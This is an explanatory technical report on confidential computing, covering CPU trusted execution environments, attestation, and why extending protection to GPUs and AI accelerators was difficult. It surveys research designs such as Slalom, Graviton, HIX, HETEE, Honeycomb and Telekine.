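# Confidential Computing on GPUs and Other AI Accelerators: Why It Was Hard and When It Became Feasible

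## Confidential computing on CPUs and what a GPU adds

Confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on it. When a customer runs a program on somebody else's machine, hardware inside the machine keeps the machine's owner from reading or altering the program's data. Makers of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run a server's ordinary software, have sold such hardware since the 2010s. AI models do most of their computing on other chips called accelerators, which are mainly graphics processing units (GPUs) but also include Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. No GPU had comparable protection until NVIDIA added it to the H100 in 2023.

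### Who can read a server's memory

Security engineers distinguish between data at rest on a disk, data in transit across a network, and data in use by a processor. Encrypting data at rest and in transit is routine. Encrypting data in use is harder because a processor cannot normally do arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Software has to decrypt the data first and place it in the server's main memory (DRAM), where it is ordinarily stored unencrypted (Kaplan, Powell and Woller, 2021, *AMD Memory Encryption*).

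Many parties can access that memory on a rented cloud server. The operating system manages every program on the machine and can read the data each one holds. Beneath the customer's operating system runs the hypervisor, software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines, each behaving like a separate computer. The provider's administrators control the hypervisor. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, also lists the provider's management tools and any attacker who has broken into one of these layers. Cohere, a company that hosts language models, says in its *Security Model* documentation that the infrastructure provider can read anything in host memory unless confidential computing prevents it.

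An attacker with physical access to the server can also tap the wiring between processor and memory, or cut the power and read the memory chips before their contents fade (a "cold boot" attack).

### What a trusted execution environment guarantees

The hardware's answer is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area whose code and data the operating system, hypervisor and operator cannot read or alter. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), the work of an industry group, defines it by three guarantees:

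- Data confidentiality: unauthorized parties cannot view data in use inside the TEE.
- Data integrity: they cannot add, remove or alter that data.
- Code integrity: they cannot add, remove or alter the code running there.

"Unauthorized" covers the host's operating system and hypervisor, the administrators, the service provider and the owner of the hardware. Confidentiality depends on the guarantee about code, because an attacker who could change the program could make it send the data out without breaking any encryption.

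None of the three ensures that the program will keep running, because an operator can always switch the machine off. The guarantees also haven't held up perfectly. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, advises customers in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) not to rely on them against a provider they consider hostile.

In AMD's version, the memory controller, the circuit on the processor chip that moves data to and from DRAM, contains an encryption engine. Data is readable inside the chip, but the engine encrypts it on its way to DRAM and decrypts it on its way back. Each protected virtual machine has its own key. A small security processor on the same chip manages the keys and never reveals them to software on the main cores. A hypervisor that reads the virtual machine's memory therefore gets ciphertext. Intel's design adds an access check. *Intel TDX Demystified*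 (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes an ownership bit attached to every 64-byte line of memory. If software outside the protected mode tries to read a line whose bit is set, the memory controller returns zeros.

All this shrinks the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. (Firmware is the low-level software that a device itself runs.) On an ordinary cloud server, the trusted computing base includes the hypervisor and the host's operating system. With a TEE, it includes only the processor, its firmware and whatever the customer runs inside the TEE. The customer still has to place a lot of trust in the chip's manufacturer. Intel publishes the source code of the software module that manages its protected virtual machines, but Cheng and colleagues observe that customers have to trust that the version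 Intel signed matches the code they reviewed.

The customer still cannot see the machine, so a dishonest operator could start an ordinary virtual machine and call it protected. With attestation, the hardware produces a signed report of what hardware is present and what firmware, software and settings it runs, and the customer checks that report remotely. In the Consortium's outline, the customer's verifier first sends a fresh challenge. The trusted hardware collects measurements, typically cryptographic fingerprints of the software it has loaded, and signs them together with the challenge. The verifier then checks the signature, compares the measurements with the values it expects, and confirms that the report contains its challenge, which shows that it is not an old report replayed.

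The customer should release secrets only after verifying the report. In the AMD procedure that Kaplan and colleagues describe, the owner withholds the key to the virtual machine's encrypted disk until the measurement has been verified. ANSSI notes that evidence of genuine hardware, by itself, proves only that a TEE exists somewhere. The fingerprint of the code links that TEE to the customer's program.

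Three other techniques sound similar but do different jobs. Disk encryption protects a file only until a program opens it. Ordinary virtual-machine isolation keeps customers apart from one another, but the hypervisor that enforces it can read every customer's data. The customer therefore depends on a large body of privileged code being free of exploitable bugs. By AMD's count, the Linux kernel alone had grown to almost 22 million lines. Homomorphic encryption, unlike the other two, allows computation on data that stays encrypted throughout.

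Homomorphic encryption would protect confidentiality better, because the machine never holds the plaintext. But a typical scheme cannot show that the machine carried out the right operations, as the Confidential Computing Consortium points out, and the technique is slow. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, judged it not yet usable at the scale that AI models require. *OTRO* (2026), a paper on hiding how a model's text-processing step accesses memory, still called it too slow for interactive use.

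### From part of a program to a whole virtual machine

The history of confidential computing on CPUs begins with phones and other devices that use Arm-designed processors. Arm's TrustZone, which elsiejang1 dates to 2004, splits the processor into a "Normal World" and a "Secure World", and software in the Normal World cannot access data in the Secure World. ANSSI leaves TrustZone out of its account of confidential computing because TrustZone lacks the remote attestation that a distant customer would need.

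Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) supplied attestation in 2015. With SGX, a developer splits a program in two. The sensitive part runs in an encrypted region called an enclave, while the rest stays outside and deals with the operating system. This keeps the trusted computing base very small, since it excludes even the operating system, but developers have to redesign their applications around the split. ANSSI also lists slow performance for programs that need a lot of memory or input and output, restrictions on programming, and no support for specialized hardware such as GPUs. Some developers instead put entire applications into enclaves along with a compatibility layer, which enlarged the trusted computing base that SGX was meant to keep small.

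AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which arrived with the company's EPYC server processors in 2017, instead encrypts a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, and applications run in it unmodified. Such a machine is called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The first version of SEV kept the contents of memory secret, but it did not protect the processor's registers, which hold the values currently in use, when control passed to the hypervisor. A second version, SEV-ES, encrypted the registers as well.

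Neither version stopped a hypervisor from corrupting a page of encrypted memory, restoring an old copy, or swapping one page for another. SEV-SNP added integrity protection to prevent these attacks. AMD (2020) described the design in a white paper, and according to Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview*, it reached processors in 2021. Intel followed with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), in which a module signed by Intel, rather than the hypervisor, manages a CVM's private memory. TDX came with Intel's fourth-generation Xeon server chips, and in 2023 only selected customers could use it.

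*Fortify Your Foundations* (2024), a study of running AI models inside TEEs, notes that protecting a whole virtual machine requires the customer to trust an entire guest operating system. In return, standard Linux software works without major changes. An SGX enclave also slows down once it outgrows a fixed region of memory. According to *OTRO*, a CVM can extend to several terabytes, which makes it better suited to large models.

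A more specific reason applies to GPUs. Programs control a GPU through a driver, part of which runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Under SGX, the kernel is outside the enclave, so the host would control that part of the driver. A CVM contains its own kernel and therefore its own driver. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) states that NVIDIA's GPU protection requires a CPU that supports CVMs, through TDX or SEV.

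### The GPU as a second computer

For security purposes, a GPU is better thought of as a separate computer than as a server component like a disk or a network card. A data-center GPU has its own processors (many parallel units for arithmetic, plus small controllers that run NVIDIA's firmware) and its own memory. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in the same package as the GPU chip and holds the model's weights and intermediate results. According to NVIDIA, the H100 has 80 GB of it.

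PCIe and NVLink connect this second computer to the rest of the system. PCIe is the standard connection between a CPU and devices such as GPUs and network cards. NVLink is NVIDIA's faster connection between GPUs. Data usually crosses PCIe by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes memory directly, without the CPU having to copy the data.

A device with unrestricted DMA could read a CVM's private memory and break its isolation, so the CPU blocks devices from that memory. Anything meant for a device must first go into shared memory, a region outside the protected area that both the device and the host can access. This isn't a problem for a disk or a network card, because the CVM encrypts the data before putting it there and the device only stores or forwards the ciphertext. Gu and colleagues point out that a GPU is different because it has to compute on what it receives,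 so code and data must end up in plaintext in its own memory.

### One request through a server with a protected CPU

Suppose a server's CPU runs a CVM but its GPUs have no protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties to a request: the model's owner, who wants to keep the weights secret; the user, who wants to keep the prompt and answer secret; and the service provider, whom the other two would prefer not to have to trust. Suppose also that the CVM has passed attestation and that the owner and user have sent it their secrets.

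1. The weights come first, before any user appears. They arrive encrypted, and the CVM decrypts them in its private memory. So far nobody outside can read them. To load them onto the GPU, the CVM copies them into shared memory, and the GPU fetches them over PCIe. An ordinary GPU expects plaintext, so the weights lie in the clear in shared memory, where the hypervisor can read them, and again on the PCIe link, where a physical probe can.

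2. The weights then stay in HBM for as long as the service runs. HBM is in the clear as well. No firewall on the GPU keeps the host out of it, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of debugging features, such as memory dumps, that could bypass the protected boundary.

3. The user's prompt arrives over an encrypted network connection that ends inside the CVM. Here the CPU's protection does its job: the prompt is readable only within the processor, and its copy in DRAM is ciphertext. The CPU converts the text into tokens, the numbered word fragments on which a language model operates.

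4. The tokens follow the route that the weights took. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) gives it as private memory, shared memory, then GPU memory by way of PCIe. The prompt is in the clear from the second of these onward. Tokens are no disguise, since anyone with the model's vocabulary list can turn them back into text.

5. The GPU computes. HBM now holds the prompt's tokens, the activations (the intermediate results of each layer) and the key-value cache, a running store of results about the text so far that saves the model from recomputing them. All of it is readable, and all of it derives from the user's words.

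6. A big model does not fit on one GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At one byte each, 500 billion parameters fill 500 GB, or at least seven H100s. The GPUs pass activations to one another over NVLink, again in the clear.

7. The answer comes back one token at a time, through PCIe and shared memory, exposed in both. Once inside the CVM it is safe again, and the CVM encrypts it for the trip to the user.

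*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) classifies prompts, activations, key-value cache and generated tokens as data in use, and calls for protecting them along with the model weights. On this server, all of this data is unencrypted at some point, and the weights, probably the most valuable part, are unencrypted the whole time. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work that showed how an eavesdropper could reconstruct deep-learning models from memory and PCIe traffic.

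One way to avoid the exposure is to keep all the computation on the CPU. *Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design* (2025) tested this with language models for chip designers worried about their trade secrets. One configuration ran entirely inside a TDX virtual machine, and it matched or beat a conventional setup when the model was small enough and there was sufficient memory. Another used the CPU for scheduling and an ordinary GPU for the computation. It was the fastest of the study's three configurations but offered no confidentiality, because the GPU processed everything in plaintext outside the protected domain.

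## Why the CPU's protection did not extend to a GPU

The obvious fix for such a server is to extend the CPU's protected area to include the GPU. Several technical obstacles prevented this, most of which came from an old assumption that the host machine is trustworthy. GPU makers also had little commercial reason to remove them.

### The CPU shuts devices out

The CPU blocks DMA to a CVM's private memory because the host could otherwise use a disk controller to copy the memory out. An exception for an ordinary GPU would be unsafe because the host controls the GPU too.

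Data for the GPU therefore has to cross shared memory and PCIe in encrypted form, and the GPU, unlike a disk, has to decrypt it. Gu and colleagues conclude that protection needs a secure channel between the CVM and the GPU. They must agree on a key that the host cannot learn, and the GPU needs circuits that can decrypt at roughly the speed of the link. The H100's PCIe connection carries up to 128 GB/s, according to NVIDIA.

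The channel has to protect commands as well as data. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018), which proposed an early design for a protected GPU, points out that an attacker who controls the host can change which program the GPU runs and with what parameters. Encryption alone would not stop the attacker from dropping a command, repeating it or sending it out of order, so each message also needs an authentication code and a running counter.

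### The host controls the GPU

A driver on the CPU manages nearly everything a GPU does. It gives each program a channel, which is a queue of commands with its own address space, and it writes the page tables that map the program's addresses to physical locations in GPU memory. To start a job, software puts commands in a buffer and writes their position to a register on the GPU. The GPU's command processor then fetches and runs them. The CPU reaches those registers and the GPU's memory through memory-mapped I/O, which assigns certain ranges of memory addresses to the device.

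A hostile driver can read a victim's GPU memory without breaking any encryption. Volos and colleagues describe how it could add an entry to its own channel's page table that points to a victim's page and then read that page, or read GPU memory directly through memory-mapped I/O. Jang, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs*, add that a hostile operating system can reroute the memory-mapped address ranges, and they cite earlier work that replaced a GPU's code while it was running. Moving the driver into a CVM prevents only some of these attacks, because the hypervisor still decides which addresses lead to which device.

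Older GPUs also did not clear memory before giving it to another program. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024), a survey of GPU attacks and defenses, describes a 2014 attack that used the leftover data to infer which web pages a victim had visited, with 95.4% accuracy. The attack needed only an ordinary user's permissions. Vendors have since patched many flaws of this kind, but a patch in the driver does not protect data from an attacker who controls the driver.

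A solution has to deny the host final control over registers and page tables, and has to clear memory before anyone else can use it. Intel's SGX enforces isolation by checking memory accesses during address translation. Volos and colleagues rejected that method for GPUs, which are so sensitive to translation delays that the checks would leave much of the chip idle.

### Identity and firmware

A secure channel protects data only if the device at the other end is trustworthy. The host could connect the CVM to a software imitation of a GPU, or to a real one with altered firmware. Jang and colleagues note that an attacker may have tampered with the GPU's BIOS, its start-up firmware, before any protection begins. A remote customer could not detect such substitution or tampering, because GPUs did not produce signed reports of their state.

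Volos and colleagues set out what the hardware would need. The manufacturer burns a secret key into each chip, and the key never leaves the package. When the GPU starts, it generates a fresh key for signing reports and signs that key with the burned-in one. A certificate authority then checks the signature against the manufacturer's list of genuine chips. The report has to include the firmware version and whether debugging is on, since a genuine GPU in a debugging mode may expose everything. The manufacturer must therefore run a registry for every chip it sells, as well as add the circuits.

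Even with a valid attestation report, the customer must still trust the firmware it identifies. GPU firmware handles secrets or controls access to them, so all of it is part of the trusted computing base. Most of NVIDIA's firmware is closed source. When Gu and colleagues studied the H100, they had to work out how its security processors functioned from patents, published diagrams and intercepted messages between the driver and the chip. An NVIDIA conference talk and the company's patents gave conflicting accounts of which processor handled attestation.

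Drivers are a somewhat smaller problem. AMD and Intel publish open-source drivers for some platforms, and NVIDIA has opened the part of its driver that runs in the kernel, but not the rest. For firmware, a workable solution is to have the GPU load only signed versions and report which ones it loaded. Customers then know which versions they are running but cannot inspect them, so they still have to trust the manufacturer for most of the code.

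### Encrypting memory at a GPU's speed

CPUs protect DRAM by encrypting everything that leaves the chip. Doing the same for a GPU means encrypting far more data per second. AMD lists 460.8 GB/s of memory bandwidth per socket for the EPYC 9654P, a 96-core server processor launched in November 2022, while NVIDIA lists 3.35 TB/s for the standard H100. The gap has since widened. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports 1.2 TB/s for Vera, NVIDIA's 2026 server CPU. NVIDIA lists a combined 800 PB/s for 40,000 of the accompanying Rubin GPUs, or about 20 TB/s each.

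| Generation | Server CPU | GPU | GPU bandwidth ÷ CPU bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | EPYC 9654P: 0.46 TB/s | H100: 3.35 TB/s | 7.3 |
| 2026 | Vera: 1.2 TB/s | Rubin: about 20 TB/s | about 17 |

In *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators*, Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2020) simulated a GPU with CPU-style encryption. They considered devices such as self-driving cars, where an attacker can attach a probe to the wiring between the GPU and its separate memory chips. The simulated GPU had an encryption engine in each of its six memory controllers. A typical engine of the time handled about 8 GB/s, so the six together handled about 48 GB/s, while the memory of such GPUs delivered 160 GB/s or more. With encryption, the GPU completed 45 to 54% fewer instructions per clock cycle on matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks. The comparable loss on CPUs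 was about 5%.

Zuo and colleagues estimate that one encryption engine takes more than a square millimeter of chip area and uses hundreds or thousands of milliwatts. An H100 would need about 420 of these 8 GB/s engines to match its memory bandwidth. This estimate overstates the problem for a 2022 chip, since newer manufacturing shrinks circuits and newer CPUs already encrypt faster. The EPYC processor has twelve memory channels with 38.4 GB/s of bandwidth each, and an H100 would need 87 copies of encryption hardware sized for one such channel.

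Encryption also requires storing extra data. In the usual method, called counter mode, the engine combines a secret key with the data's address and a version number to produce a one-time mask, then applies the mask to the data. The engine can compute the mask while the data is still on its way from memory, which hides the delay. But every block needs its own version number, which changes with each write. According to *MGX* (2020), a proposal for lower-overhead memory protection on accelerators, Intel's SGX stores a 56-bit version number for every 64 bytes of data, which adds 11% to both storage and memory traffic. On an 80 GB H100, the version numbers would take up almost 9 GB. Detecting tampering also requires a tree of cryptographic fingerprints covering the whole memory.

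*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) later estimated that encrypting all of an H100's memory traffic would take about 11% of its computing power, which makes encryption look more practical. Encryption software running on the GPU would probably take much more, because the calculation assumes a peak rate that the H100 reaches only on matrix arithmetic, and encryption is a different kind of work. Dedicated circuits could reduce the overhead.

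Volos and colleagues left GPU memory unencrypted to avoid the overhead of encrypting it. A CPU's DRAM sits on separate modules, and an attacker can tap the copper traces that lead to them. HBM sits inside the GPU's package, connected through a layer of silicon that is extremely hard to reach without destroying something. If that is secure enough, the GPU only has to block outside requests for the data.

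NVIDIA made the same choice. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding model weights in GPU memory, states that both Hopper, the H100's generation, and its successor, Blackwell, control access to HBM but do not encrypt it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) instead states that Blackwell's B100 encrypts its memory, but the study could not test one because no cloud provider then offered a B100 with its protections enabled.

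### Counters and timing

An attacker can learn what a GPU is doing without reading its memory. Performance counters, which tally events such as memory accesses, help programmers find slow code, but attackers can use them too. Wang and Oswald describe a 2020 attack in which a program in one virtual machine shared a GPU with a victim in another. The program used the counters to recover the types of layers in the victim's neural network and their settings, with accuracies between 76.9% and 100%. Another attack that year used only the addresses and volume of memory traffic, so encrypting the data would not have stopped it. An attacker can even recover an encryption key from a program running on a GPU using timing alone.

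Switching off the counters is easy, and giving each GPU to a single customer prevents other customers from spying through a shared GPU. The host is harder to deal with because it carries the encrypted messages between the CVM and the GPU, so it can see their timing and size. Hiding that pattern requires sending messages on a schedule that does not depend on the data and padding them to disguise their size, both of which waste capacity.

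Volos et al. and Jang et al. left such side channels out of scope. In *Telekine*, Hunt, Jia et al. (2020) argued that this was too large an omission for cloud GPUs and demonstrated a new attack to support their argument. Their objection seems fair for prompts, where a small leak may identify what a user asked. It is weaker for model weights, because timing patterns usually reveal a network's architecture long before its billions of individual values.

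### Models that span many chips

A protected GPU that exchanges plaintext with its neighbors still exposes the model. NVLink gives each H100 900 GB/s of bandwidth to other GPUs, seven times what PCIe provides, and any encryption must match that speed or the GPUs will wait for one another's data. Each GPU must also verify its neighbors before accepting their traffic. Otherwise the host could add a GPU with its protections turned off and use it to collect the others' data.

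The alternative is to send everything through the CPU over the slower, encrypted route. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that protected H100s had to do this because their NVLink connections were not secure. Blackwell encrypts the links, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Encryption has to keep up as the links get faster. NVIDIA rates the NVLink generation used with Rubin at 3.6 TB/s between GPUs, which is faster than an H100 can read its own memory.

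### Long lead times and few customers

Overcoming most of these obstacles required changes to the chip that only its manufacturer could make. Gu and colleagues note that outsiders could test Graviton only by emulating the missing hardware, because NVIDIA's GPUs are proprietary. Even a willing manufacturer has to add new circuits to a design years before the chip goes on sale. Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave this delay as a reason to build their system, Honeycomb, entirely in software.

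Customers were not pressing for GPU protection either. At an October 2025 workshop of the Confidential Computing Consortium, elsiejang1 learned that NVIDIA had begun its research six years earlier, around 2019, because one customer asked. The feature shipped about four years after that. One secondhand remark is weak evidence about a whole market, and customers with sensitive data may have avoided cloud GPUs without saying why. Still, demand seems to have remained the deciding factor elsewhere. Google's representative at the same workshop said that more demand might put similar protection for TPUs on the company's roadmap.

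### Keeping the model on the CPU

Customers who could not wait for a new GPU could run the whole computation in a CPU enclave. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) measured how well this worked with SGX. The processors of the time gave enclaves 128 MB of protected memory, but the image-recognition network VGG16 took up about 500 MB. The CPU had to keep moving pieces of the network in and out of protected memory, which slowed it badly. An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast.

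CVMs later removed the memory limit, but they could not make the CPU's memory faster. A language model reads its weights from memory on every pass, and each pass usually produces one token. For a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each, the EPYC processor could read the 70 GB of weights at most 6.6 times a second, while the H100 could read them 48 times. A server can share each pass among many users, but arithmetic then becomes the bottleneck, and a GPU's advantage in arithmetic is even greater than its advantage in memory speed. CPU-only protection therefore suits small models and users who can accept slow responses.

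### Slalom: masked arithmetic on an untrusted GPU

Tramèr and Boneh proposed a compromise in which the enclave controls the computation and an ordinary GPU does the heavy arithmetic on disguised numbers. This works because most of a neural network's computation is linear, meaning it multiplies inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. In VGG16, the nonlinear steps take only about 1.5% of the computing time on a CPU, so the enclave can do them itself.

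For a linear function *f*, an input *x* and a random mask *r*,

*f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*).

The enclave picks a mask *r* and computes *f*(*r*) in advance. When a user's input *x* arrives, the enclave sends *x* + *r* to the GPU, then subtracts *f*(*r*) from the result. Suppose a layer multiplies by 3, the input is 5 and the mask is 40. The GPU receives 45 and returns 135, and the enclave subtracts 120 to get 15. The real system does its arithmetic modulo a large prime, wrapping around like a clock, so that a masked value reveals nothing about the input.

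The GPU might also return wrong answers. To check that a matrix *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, the enclave picks a random vector *s* and compares *Cs* with *A*(*Bs*). For matrices with *n* rows and columns, this takes about 3*n*² multiplications, compared with *n*³ for computing the product the ordinary way. The check misses a wrong answer only if the two results happen to match for that vector. With two checks per layer, a cheating host had less than one chance in 22 billion of getting the enclave to accept a wrong answer over a 50-layer network.

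Tramèr and Boneh ran Slalom on a desktop Intel processor with an NVIDIA TITAN XP. With both masking and checking on, it processed images 4 to 11 times as fast as the enclave alone. Converting the networks to whole-number arithmetic reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. An unprotected GPU was 50 times as fast as the enclave, so even Slalom's best result was less than a quarter of the GPU's speed.

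The speedup also excludes preparation time. Computing *f*(*r*) takes the enclave as much linear arithmetic as processing a real input, and the enclave can use each mask only once. The method therefore helps when requests arrive in bursts and the enclave can prepare between them, but the enclave would fall behind on a constantly busy service.

Slalom had worse problems with large models. It does not hide the weights from the GPU, which uses them to compute *f*, so it cannot keep a company's model secret. Data has to travel between the enclave and the GPU at every layer, more than 50 MB for a single image in VGG16. Training changes the weights after every batch, which makes the prepared values useless. In language models, the attention step multiplies two matrices that both come from the user's text, so there is no fixed *f* to prepare for.

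Slalom's exact arithmetic also suits modern accelerators poorly because it relies on double-precision numbers. NVIDIA rates the H100's matrix units at 67 trillion operations a second in double precision and up to 1,979 trillion in a 16-bit format common in AI.

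## Research designs for protected accelerators, 2018 to 2023

Slalom left the GPU outside the protected area and disguised the data it sent there. Between 2018 and 2023, other research groups tried to bring the accelerator inside. Each had to decide where to draw the trust boundary and, most importantly, who would control the device while it ran a customer's job. Wang and Oswald found that most GPU designs relied on a CPU TEE to protect the driver, but several groups tried to leave the driver, or even the whole host CPU, outside the boundary. Only Vaswani, Volos and colleagues put new security circuits into a manufactured accelerator, which they described in *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022).

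### Graviton: a boundary inside the GPU

Volos and colleagues designed Graviton to trust only the GPU package and the customer's own software, which would run in a CPU enclave. The untrusted driver still chose where in GPU memory to put each program's data, but it could no longer write the page tables directly. It had to send every change to the GPU's command processor, which checked the request before carrying it out.

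For these checks, the command processor kept a table of who owned each 4 KB page of memory. It enforced four rules:

- A page belonging to one customer could not appear in another customer's address space.
- The driver could not release a page without an authorization code, which only the customer's key could produce.
- The host could not reach the page through memory-mapped I/O.
- The GPU cleared the page before anyone else used it.

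The table would take up 12 MB on a GPU with 6 GB of memory, or about 0.2%. The design did not change the GPU's cores, memory controller or address-translation hardware. A hostile driver could still shut down a customer's job, because the system needed some way to recover memory from crashed programs. But the command processor wiped the memory before releasing it, so the customer's work was lost but the data was not exposed.

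The team emulated the new commands in software on the host and ran the computation on a GTX Titan Black. They did not move the customer's software into an enclave. They reported overheads of 17 to 33%, but the 17% figure, for an image classifier, assumes a command-decryption circuit that the GPU did not have. With decryption in software, training the classifier took 53% longer.

Encryption also slowed bulk transfers. Copying 64 MB between the CPU and the GPU normally took 11 milliseconds but took 177 with encryption, which cut the transfer rate from about 6 GB/s to less than 0.4 GB/s. Neither chip had circuits for all the cryptography that Graviton used, so both did part of it in software. Graviton also worked with only one GPU at a time.

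### HIX: a boundary on the CPU side

Jang and colleagues developed HIX in parallel with Graviton but made the opposite choice, changing the CPU and leaving the GPU unmodified. HIX moved the critical parts of the driver from the operating system into a dedicated SGX enclave, and only that enclave could reach the GPU's registers.

The design required new hardware in three places. New SGX instructions recorded which enclave owned which GPU. The CPU's address-translation hardware checked that record whenever a program tried to access the GPU. The PCIe root complex, which connects the CPU to its devices, locked the route to the GPU and discarded any request to change it. If the operating system killed the enclave, the GPU stayed locked until a full restart cleared its memory.

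Customers ran their own programs in separate enclaves. They encrypted their data and put it in ordinary shared memory. The GPU fetched the data from there, and a program on the GPU decrypted it. In principle, the same scheme could have protected any accelerator attached by PCIe.

The unmodified GPU was also HIX's main weakness. The GPU could not sign a report about itself, so the enclave had to read and check the GPU's start-up firmware, reset the GPU, and rely on the root complex to confirm that it was a physical device. Someone with access to the server could inject commands into the PCIe link or read the GPU's memory. Jang and colleagues left such attacks out of scope. HIX also did not support direct transfers between GPUs.

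The HIX researchers tested their design by emulating the modified CPU in a virtual machine connected to a real GTX 580, a GPU with 1.5 GB of memory. Nine standard benchmark programs ran 26.8% slower on average, and the worst of them ran 154% slower. The slowdown depended on how much computing a program did for each byte it moved. Multiplying two matrices with 11,264 rows and columns took 6.3% longer under HIX, but adding them took more than twice as long. Three of the smaller benchmarks ran faster because HIX started tasks more quickly than the software it was compared with, so the average somewhat understates how much the protection slows programs.

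### HETEE: a boundary around a chassis

*Enabling Rack-scale Confidential Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2020) presented HETEE, which placed the security boundary around a chassis instead of requiring a new GPU, as Graviton did, or a new CPU, as HIX did. Vaswani and colleagues describe the chassis as tamper-resistant and containing computing nodes, ordinary accelerators, a PCIe switch and a security controller. Remote customers could verify the controller and open an encrypted channel to the chassis.

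An earlier account of the design, *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2019), describes how the PCIe switches attached an accelerator to the controller's address space for protected work and hid it from the host. A hostile driver on the host therefore had no device to attack. Customers had to trust the controller and its software, which the designers kept small and specialized. The accelerators did the complicated work of parsing and processing customers' tasks, so a malicious task had little chance of taking over the controller.

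HETEE suited a rack of mixed accelerators because none of them needed its own security features. But data traveled unencrypted between the controller and the accelerators, so an attacker with a PCIe logic analyzer could record it. The 2019 paper concluded that HETEE needed physical tamper resistance and proposed protective enclosures for the rack, server or adapter. The design was supposed to keep out the data center operator, among others, but the operator had physical possession of the enclosure, so a customer's protection depended on how well it resisted tampering.

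### Honeycomb: checking programs before they run

*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used software to isolate customers' GPU programs from one another. A validator examined each program's machine code before the GPU ran it and rejected the program unless every memory access stayed within permitted regions.

One of their examples is a program that fills an array with a number. It runs 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes one 4-byte value. Thread *t* of block *g* writes to the address

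*base* + 4 × (256*g* + *t*).

The largest possible values are *g* = 127 and *t* = 255, so the program can never write beyond the 131,072 bytes that start at *base*. The validator only has to check that a block of that size fits in the program's private region. Because *base* is unknown in advance, the validator records a limit on it, and a monitor checks the actual value each time the program starts.

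This works well for neural networks because most of their GPU programs access memory in regular patterns. It fails when a program uses a value from one array to find a location in another, because the validator cannot predict that location. Developers then had to add runtime checks. The image network ResNet18 and the language model BERT needed no such checks for inference, the use of a trained model.

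Validation did not restrain the GPU driver, so Honeycomb ran it in a separate virtual machine above a small monitor that intercepted the driver's commands to the GPU. A second monitor, inside each customer's CVM, encrypted the data sent to the GPU and blocked programs that had not been validated. While modeling how the driver should start the GPU, the team found five security bugs in AMD's Linux driver, which its developers then fixed.

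Mai and colleagues tested Honeycomb on an AMD RX 6900 XT, a consumer graphics card, and reported an overhead of about 2% for BERT and for training a small GPT model. Because every program had passed validation, two applications could exchange unencrypted data directly in GPU memory, up to 529 times as fast as through an encrypted buffer on the host.

The Honeycomb paper also reports a trusted computing base 18 times smaller than that of comparable Linux-based systems. Wang and Oswald caution against comparing the security of two TEEs by size alone, which seems right here because Honeycomb assumed a lot about the hardware. It needed a trusted path to the GPU, through a secure PCIe link or tamper detection on the server, and it relied on the GPU to verify its own firmware. The GPU signed no report, so the customer's evidence came from the CVM and the monitor. The prototype did not yet protect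 the driver's virtual machine with SEV-SNP.

### Telekine: hiding when the GPU works

Honeycomb excluded timing attacks from its threat model, as Graviton and HIX had. Hunt and colleagues demonstrated a timing attack that works even if the operating system never sees unencrypted data. An image-recognition network runs roughly one GPU program per layer, and the host can observe when each program finishes. Because the time each layer takes depends slightly on the picture, these timings leak information about it.

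The researchers collected these timings from a network called ResNet50 running on AMD hardware and trained a second model on them. The second model distinguished two kinds of picture with 78% accuracy and four kinds with 42%, compared with 50% and 25% for guessing. When all 32 pictures in a batch were of the same kind, its accuracy on four kinds rose to 65%. The total running time alone revealed little. In preliminary tests the attack was much weaker on NVIDIA GPUs, so the result does not show that every cloud GPU leaked this much.

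The Telekine defense moved the application and the GPU libraries to the customer's computer. In the cloud, the customer had to trust only the GPU, and Telekine treated the server's CPU as part of the network. The customer's computer sent encrypted messages on a fixed schedule. For neural networks, it sent 512 commands every 15 milliseconds and moved 1 MB of data in each direction every 30 milliseconds. It split long transfers, padded short ones, and sent dummy commands when there was no work.

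Keeping operations in order without revealing their timing was difficult. On an ordinary GPU, a transfer waits for the previous program to finish, which reveals how long that program took. Telekine sent data and programs in two independent streams. Each block of data ended with a tag, and a small program on the GPU waited for the right tag before letting the computation continue. The traffic looked the same to the host whether the GPU was busy or idle.

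Telekine required a GPU with protections like Graviton's, which nobody had built. The GPU also had to avoid signaling when it finished a program and accept new commands at a steady rate, even when busy. Hunt and colleagues used an unprotected Radeon RX Vega 64 and imitated the overhead of decrypting commands.

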